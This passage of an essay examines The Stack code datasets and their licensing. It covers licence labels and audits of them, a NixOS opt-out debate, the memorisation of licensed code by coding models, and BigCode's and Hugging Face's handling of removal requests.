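For each remaining file, the dataset records the repository, the exact commit (the saved state of the project) and the detected licences. These details don't include the original notice, but they are enough to find it on GitHub if the repository is still public and belongs to the right person.

Hugging Face also publishes a much larger collection. *The Stack v3* describes this full corpus as more than 110 terabytes, with all the near-duplicates kept, their groups numbered and names left in place. A patient user could look up the stranger's file, find Ruiz's version in the same group and probably recover her LICENSE file. But the full corpus may also expose email addresses, passwords and other personal data. Hugging Face could reduce this conflict between privacy and credit by storing copyright lines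 separately before it redacts the code.

### Training and output

The objection is weaker when applied to training. A developer that copies MIT-licensed files onto its own computers can comply by keeping the licences with them. It is less clear whether the trained model is itself a copy, or a "substantial portion", of any one project. Butterick accepts that a fair-use exception for training would override the licence terms, but adds that a model's output might not qualify even if its training did.

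Training can still make attribution harder. When Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2, BigCode's second generation of models, they put the repository name and file paths before the code only half the time, so that the model could also work without them. This is sensible for code completion, but a developer who wanted a model to supply notices with its suggestions would have to prepare the data differently, first by keeping the notices that the pipeline removes.

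At the output stage, whether a licence is violated depends on what the model produces. Even Butterick thought that single-line completions probably cause no violations worth worrying about. But anyone who ships a long function that closely matches Ruiz's should include her notice. The Copilot ruling does not change this. CCIA supported GitHub in court but accepts that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright liability.

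### The replies, and the NixOS debate

The best case against both objections comes from other open-source programmers. In July 2026, a contributor to NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, asked the project to remove its repositories from The Stack. The contributor called the dataset stolen and complained of being unable to withdraw contributions from repositories the organisation owned. The thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, is unusually good because several participants disagreed with the request even though they dislike AI companies.

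One participant asked why anybody would contribute to an MIT-licensed project while objecting to a use the licence permits. The licence lets people deal in the software "without restriction", which the participant thought plainly covers a training dataset. As a young free-software advocate, they had learned to imagine their worst enemy using their code in the way they would like least. They argued that a programmer who can't accept that should choose a different licence at the start rather than complain "long after the fact".

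This is a strong answer to the consent objection. Open source works because users don't have to ask permission, and if authors could approve each new use, nobody could safely build on their code. The answer is weaker on attribution, because the MIT sentence that grants permission "without restriction" also sets conditions, including that copies carry the copyright notice. The contributor who started the thread had accepted MIT partly because it requires that notice.

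Another participant noted that the condition covers only copies and "substantial portions", and doubted that a language model would often reproduce enough code to trigger it. That is a good point about output, since most suggestions are short or generic, but it does not apply to a dataset that contains whole files. A third participant distinguished building the dataset from training on it. The contributor objected to both, and said that Hugging Face leaves users to match files with their licences. Someone replied that v3 detects licences itself. Both were partly right, because v3 supplies the name of the licence but usually not the notice.

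The participant who raised "substantial portions" also wrote, wrongly, that the US Supreme Court had ruled that training a language model is fair use. The Court's copyright decision of March 2026, *Cox v. Sony*, was about when a service provider is liable for its users' infringement, as Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) explains. Another participant cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a court did find training to be fair use, but a single district judge made that decision.

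The advice to choose another licence is also difficult to act on. Copyleft licences do not forbid training, and a licence that did would not count as open source, because the standard definition rules out discrimination against fields of use. On the Linux news site LWN, the commenter bluca (2022, in *DeVault*) made this point about licences that would allow data mining only by people the author likes. Butterick also opposes a ban on training, which he considers contrary to the spirit of open source. An author who wants to allow everything except training must therefore use a licence that is not open source or rely on something outside the licence.

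According to bluca, European law allows text and data mining for any purpose, but commercial miners must respect an author's decision to opt out. This supports BigCode's choice of opt-out over opt-in, although opting out would be easier if authors could do it once for all datasets. The first critic in the Hugging Face thread wanted something similar for code, modelled on robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

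Some NixOS contributors wanted their work in the dataset. One encouraged developers to train on it because their models would get better at Nix, the project's configuration language. The same contributor planned to put the removal request on the steering committee's agenda. The committee would have to decide for everyone, since BigCode's removal system goes by who owns the repository. Asking permission first would not fix this if the request also went to the owner. To respect each contributor's wishes, Hugging Face would have to work out who wrote which lines. It could not do that from v3, because the crawler did not collect the projects' histories.

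## What the record shows about licences, copied code and removal requests

When BigCode released the first version of The Stack, it said that the dataset contained only permissively licensed code. However, v1.0 included files under three weak copyleft licences that BigCode had mislabelled as permissive, the MPL, the LGPL and the Eclipse Public License (EPL). Kocetkov and colleagues learned of the mistake after finishing their experiments. They did not repeat the experiments, because the mislabelled files made up less than 0.5% of the Python data and were unlikely to have changed the results. BigCode removed the files in v1.1. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, every file in the corrected dataset has a permissive licence, to the best of the curators' knowledge.

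### Unlicensed code in v2 and v3

BigCode kept unlicensed code out of v1 but included it in v2 in 2024. Lozhkov and colleagues call this the main difference between the two versions. They say they left out code under commercial licences because its creators did not intend it for commercial use. They also excluded copyleft code because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and because there was relatively little of it. They do not explain there why they included unlicensed code.

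It is strange that The Stack v2 excludes GPL code, which anyone may copy on certain terms, but includes code with no licence, which nobody has been given permission to copy. BigCode may have been responding to complaints, which came mostly from copyleft programmers, but a programmer's silence is a poor reason to presume permission.

The new rule also reversed what happens when the software fails to find a licence. GH Archive listed no licence for 97% of the repositories in v2, so BigCode ran ScanCode, but only on files whose names suggest a licence. A LICENSE file in the folder src/lib, for example, covers only the code in that folder and its subfolders. If the top folder also has a licence, both licences apply to that code.

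Hugging Face uses the same method for v3. It labels a file "permissive" if ScanCode finds at least one permissive licence for it and no conflicting one. It labels a file "no_license" if ScanCode finds no licence, or only other legal texts such as contributor agreements. Hugging Face excludes all other files.

If a programmer puts a GPL notice at the top of every source file but adds no separate licence file, ScanCode finds no licence, because it doesn't read ordinary source files in this pipeline. The code then enters v3 as "no_license". Whenever ScanCode misses a restrictive licence in this way, v3 lets in code that v1's rule would have excluded for having no detected licence.

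Unlicensed code probably makes up a large part of v2. For 32 popular programming languages, the near-deduplicated data grew from 181 million files in v1 to 784 million in v2, although some of the growth came from newer repositories. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) audited v2 in *Cracks in The Stack* and found 60.9 million files that originated in a different project from the one v2 lists. The dataset labels 62% of these files as having no licence. All of them had been copied between projects, so the share in the whole dataset may be different.

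Hugging Face's code team released v3 in July 2026. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team credits BigCode's groundwork on filters, the detection of personal information and dataset governance. The team kept the rule on unlicensed code, which has more serious consequences in v3 because v3 distributes the files themselves. Hugging Face tells users to follow each file's original licence, but an unlicensed file has none, so the company needs some other legal basis, such as fair use, for distributing it. Opting out gives developers who chose the MIT licence a choice beyond the terms they set, but it is the only say developers have over the use of their unlicensed code.

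A developer who wants to avoid the problem can discard every file labelled "no_license" or use the Common Pile, a dataset that contains only permissively licensed material. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code* (2025) describes the Common Pile as an improvement on v2. But both approaches depend on accurate labels, and the Common Pile's creators warn that people often redistribute work under the wrong licence, a practice they call "license laundering".

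### Audits of the licence labels

Jahanshahi and Mockus, at the University of Tennessee, checked v2's labels against World of Code, a research archive of the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. The archive identifies each version of a file by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so the researchers could find every project that had contained an identical copy. They treated the project with the earliest copy as the origin and compared its licence with v2's label.

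Of the 583 million different files in the full dataset, 90.3 million had appeared in more than one project. For 67% of these, v2 lists a project other than the origin. Often this makes no difference to the type of licence, as the researchers' counts for these 60.9 million files show:

| Licence of the original project | Labelled permissive in v2 | Labelled as having no licence in v2 |
|---|---|---|
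| Permissive | 11.8 million | 9.3 million |
| None found | 10.3 million | 26.6 million |
| Restrictive | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |

About 2.9 million files in BigCode's full dataset, or 0.5%, came from projects with restrictive licences. The smaller version prepared for training contained about 286,000 such files, or 0.3%. BigCode therefore largely succeeded in keeping such code out, at least where an exact copy makes its origin traceable.

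The permissive labels look much less reliable. Of the 23.1 million files in the table that v2 labels permissive, 49% came from a project with a restrictive licence or none. A developer who kept only the "permissive" files would keep these too. In the other direction, v2 labels 9.3 million files from permissively licensed projects as unlicensed. Their authors probably asked for attribution, but users can't tell this from the label.

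These figures are estimates. The method misses copies with even one changed character, which would make the true number of errors higher. But it also assumes that a project's licence covers every file in it, and some files have their own licence. The earliest public copy may not be the original either, because the code may have been written elsewhere first.

A broader audit found more copyleft code. *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) listed 53 language models trained on code and compared their public training datasets with a collection of strong copyleft code. Of 514 million files, 38 million (7.4%) were exact duplicates of files in that collection, and every dataset examined contained some. The 7.4% figure combines several datasets, so it is not an error rate for The Stack. A match also doesn't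 prove a violation, because GPL projects often borrow permissively licensed files, which keep their original terms.

The comments at the top of source files are better evidence because authors often state their terms there. Katzy and colleagues examined 171 million of these comments and found strong copyleft licences in 16 million. Another 11 million discouraged copying but did not name a licence. BigCode's method for v2 would overlook both groups unless the repository also had a suitable licence file. Scanning the opening comments would catch many of these cases, but doing so for billions of files would take much more computing. v3 uses the same method with newer tools, so its labels probably contain similar errors.

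### Copied code without its notice

Models can reproduce licensed code closely, but in most tests they rarely do. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared methods (functions that belong to a class) written by ChatGPT with existing copyleft code. In the worst case, 3.35% of the generated methods potentially violated a copyleft licence. When the prompt contained only the method's signature and a comment describing it, ChatGPT's version usually differed substantially from the original. Giving it more context made close matches more likely. This matters for current coding assistants, which usually read much of a project before writing code.

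Other researchers tested whether 14 popular models could give the right licence for code they reproduced. Even among the top performers, 0.88% to 2.01% of the output was strikingly similar to existing open-source code. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, particularly for copyleft code. The Copilot plaintiffs made a similar complaint, and these results suggest that the problem was not confined to Copilot.

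A rate of 1% is low for a single suggestion, but if everyday work resembled the tests, a programmer who accepted ten substantial suggestions a day would get a close match about once every two weeks. The ChatGPT figure covers only resemblances to copyleft code. It omits resemblances to MIT and BSD code, a large category that also requires a notice. However, similar code is not always copied, because there are a limited number of sensible ways to write a short function.

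Katzy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 81% of the top 100 outputs from BigCode's StarCoder were direct copies of code on GitHub, compared with 75% for InCoder, another open model. The experiment shows that StarCoder had memorised a good deal of its training data, but the top 100 outputs are not a sample of what an ordinary user would see. The same researchers studied the CodeParrot model and found that the text it most often repeated from memory was licence information. Language models evidently learn the wording of licences very well, but they are much worse at matching it to the code it belongs to.

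CodeParrot was also more likely to repeat code that appeared many times in its training data. BigCode began removing near-duplicates to improve its models, and this has therefore probably reduced copying as well. Some repetition remained, because BigCode trained the StarCoder2 models on the same data between four and a half and just over five times.

BigCode's licence filter probably makes a model less likely to repeat copyleft code, because a model trained mostly on permissive code has seen less of it. *CodeIPPrompt* (2023) tested open models and commercial products with prompts built from licensed code, and found violations in all of them. It attributed the violations to the large proportion of restrictively licensed code in the training data, some of which developers had included deliberately.

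The filter doesn't stop the model from repeating permissive code, but it makes the likely violation less serious. Somebody who unknowingly ships an MIT-licensed function can add the missing notice, while somebody who ships GPL code may have to rewrite it or release their own program's source. None of these tests compared a StarCoder model with a similar one trained without the filter, so they don't show how large the benefit is. They also used models much older than today's best. Katzy and colleagues note that larger models tend to memorise more, so newer models may not copy less.

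### Removal requests

BigCode removed code for people who asked before its deadlines. It applied requests received by 15 November 2022 to v1.1 of The Stack, and those received by 9 February 2023 to v1.2. According to The Turing Way, an open handbook on data science, 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced its plans on X, added the new repositories to its search tool and accepted requests until 20 November 2023. Lozhkov and colleagues then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. This removed 22,066 files from the source code, compared with 59,442 removed as possible malware.

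These numbers could mean that few programmers objected or that few had heard of The Stack. Later counts suggest that lack of awareness was a large part of the reason. A commenter in *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 requests on GitHub and thought that BigCode had not acted on the earliest ones. Another critic said on social media that 99.8% of the requests were still marked open, including some from March 2023.

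An open request is weak evidence that BigCode ignored it. GitHub requests stay open until somebody closes them, so BigCode could have removed the code without closing the request. BigCode seems to have made at least one later removal, since a programmer wrote in a second complaint titled *Legal issue(s)* that its search tool listed their code as removed from v2.1. Still, BigCode offered removal as a form of control, and leaving hundreds of requests open is a poor record because people had to go back to the search tool to find out whether their request had worked.

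The same programmer's more serious complaint was that Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, which contained the code. This did not break BigCode's promise, which was only to exclude code from later versions. But BigCode's terms for v1 require users to replace old copies so that removals take effect, and such a rule achieves little if the publisher itself keeps offering the old version.

The original dataset has a similar problem. Code from a programmer who opted out in 2024 may be absent from v3 but remain in v1, which people still use. BigCode had warned that its quarterly schedule might change, and its list of v1 releases ends with v1.2. The next published deadline, nine months later, was for v2. Hugging Face has recorded 20,100 downloads of the near-deduplicated v1 in a single month.

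BigCode applied opt-out requests to the source code, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and discussion threads in StarCoder2's training data, but not to the documentation it had collected from websites and package managers. The model could still learn from a library's manual after the library's author had opted out.

For v3, Hugging Face says that it applied opt-out requests before release and will remove more code before each update. BigCode found it difficult to eliminate copies of a removed file that came from other people's repositories. Hugging Face is better placed to find them because, according to its page for the full corpus, it has a record of every repository that contains a given file, along with group numbers for near-duplicates. If it found one, it would have to decide whether one author's objection is reason to remove a copy that somebody else is publishing under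 a valid MIT licence.

### Models already trained

Removing a file from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text in a file. The finished model uses only these weights, not the dataset. Each file's influence is spread across many weights that other files also shaped, so there is no separate entry to delete. Developers can block certain outputs, but the dependable way to remove a file's influence is to retrain the model without it. The largest StarCoder2 model processed about four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, so BigCode could hardly retrain it for every removal request.

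The programmer who complained about v2.0.1 also objected that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that version before most people had asked for removal. The counts support this, with removals for 91 users and organisations before training and more than 1,700 requests later. The programmer's claim that BigCode had disregarded its own rule about updating the dataset is weaker. That rule, in v1's terms, covers copies of the data and does not mention models, and BigCode could not have acted in November 2023 on requests it had yet to receive. It could have given programmers more notice, though, which mattered because the deadline was effectively final. Lozhkov and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing a model is nearly impossible once its weights are public.

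In the NixOS thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, one participant asked what the project would gain by removing its code now, when commercial coding models had surely trained on it already. The contributor who wanted to opt out replied that removal had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. That is a realistic view of what removal can do, if developers use the updated dataset.
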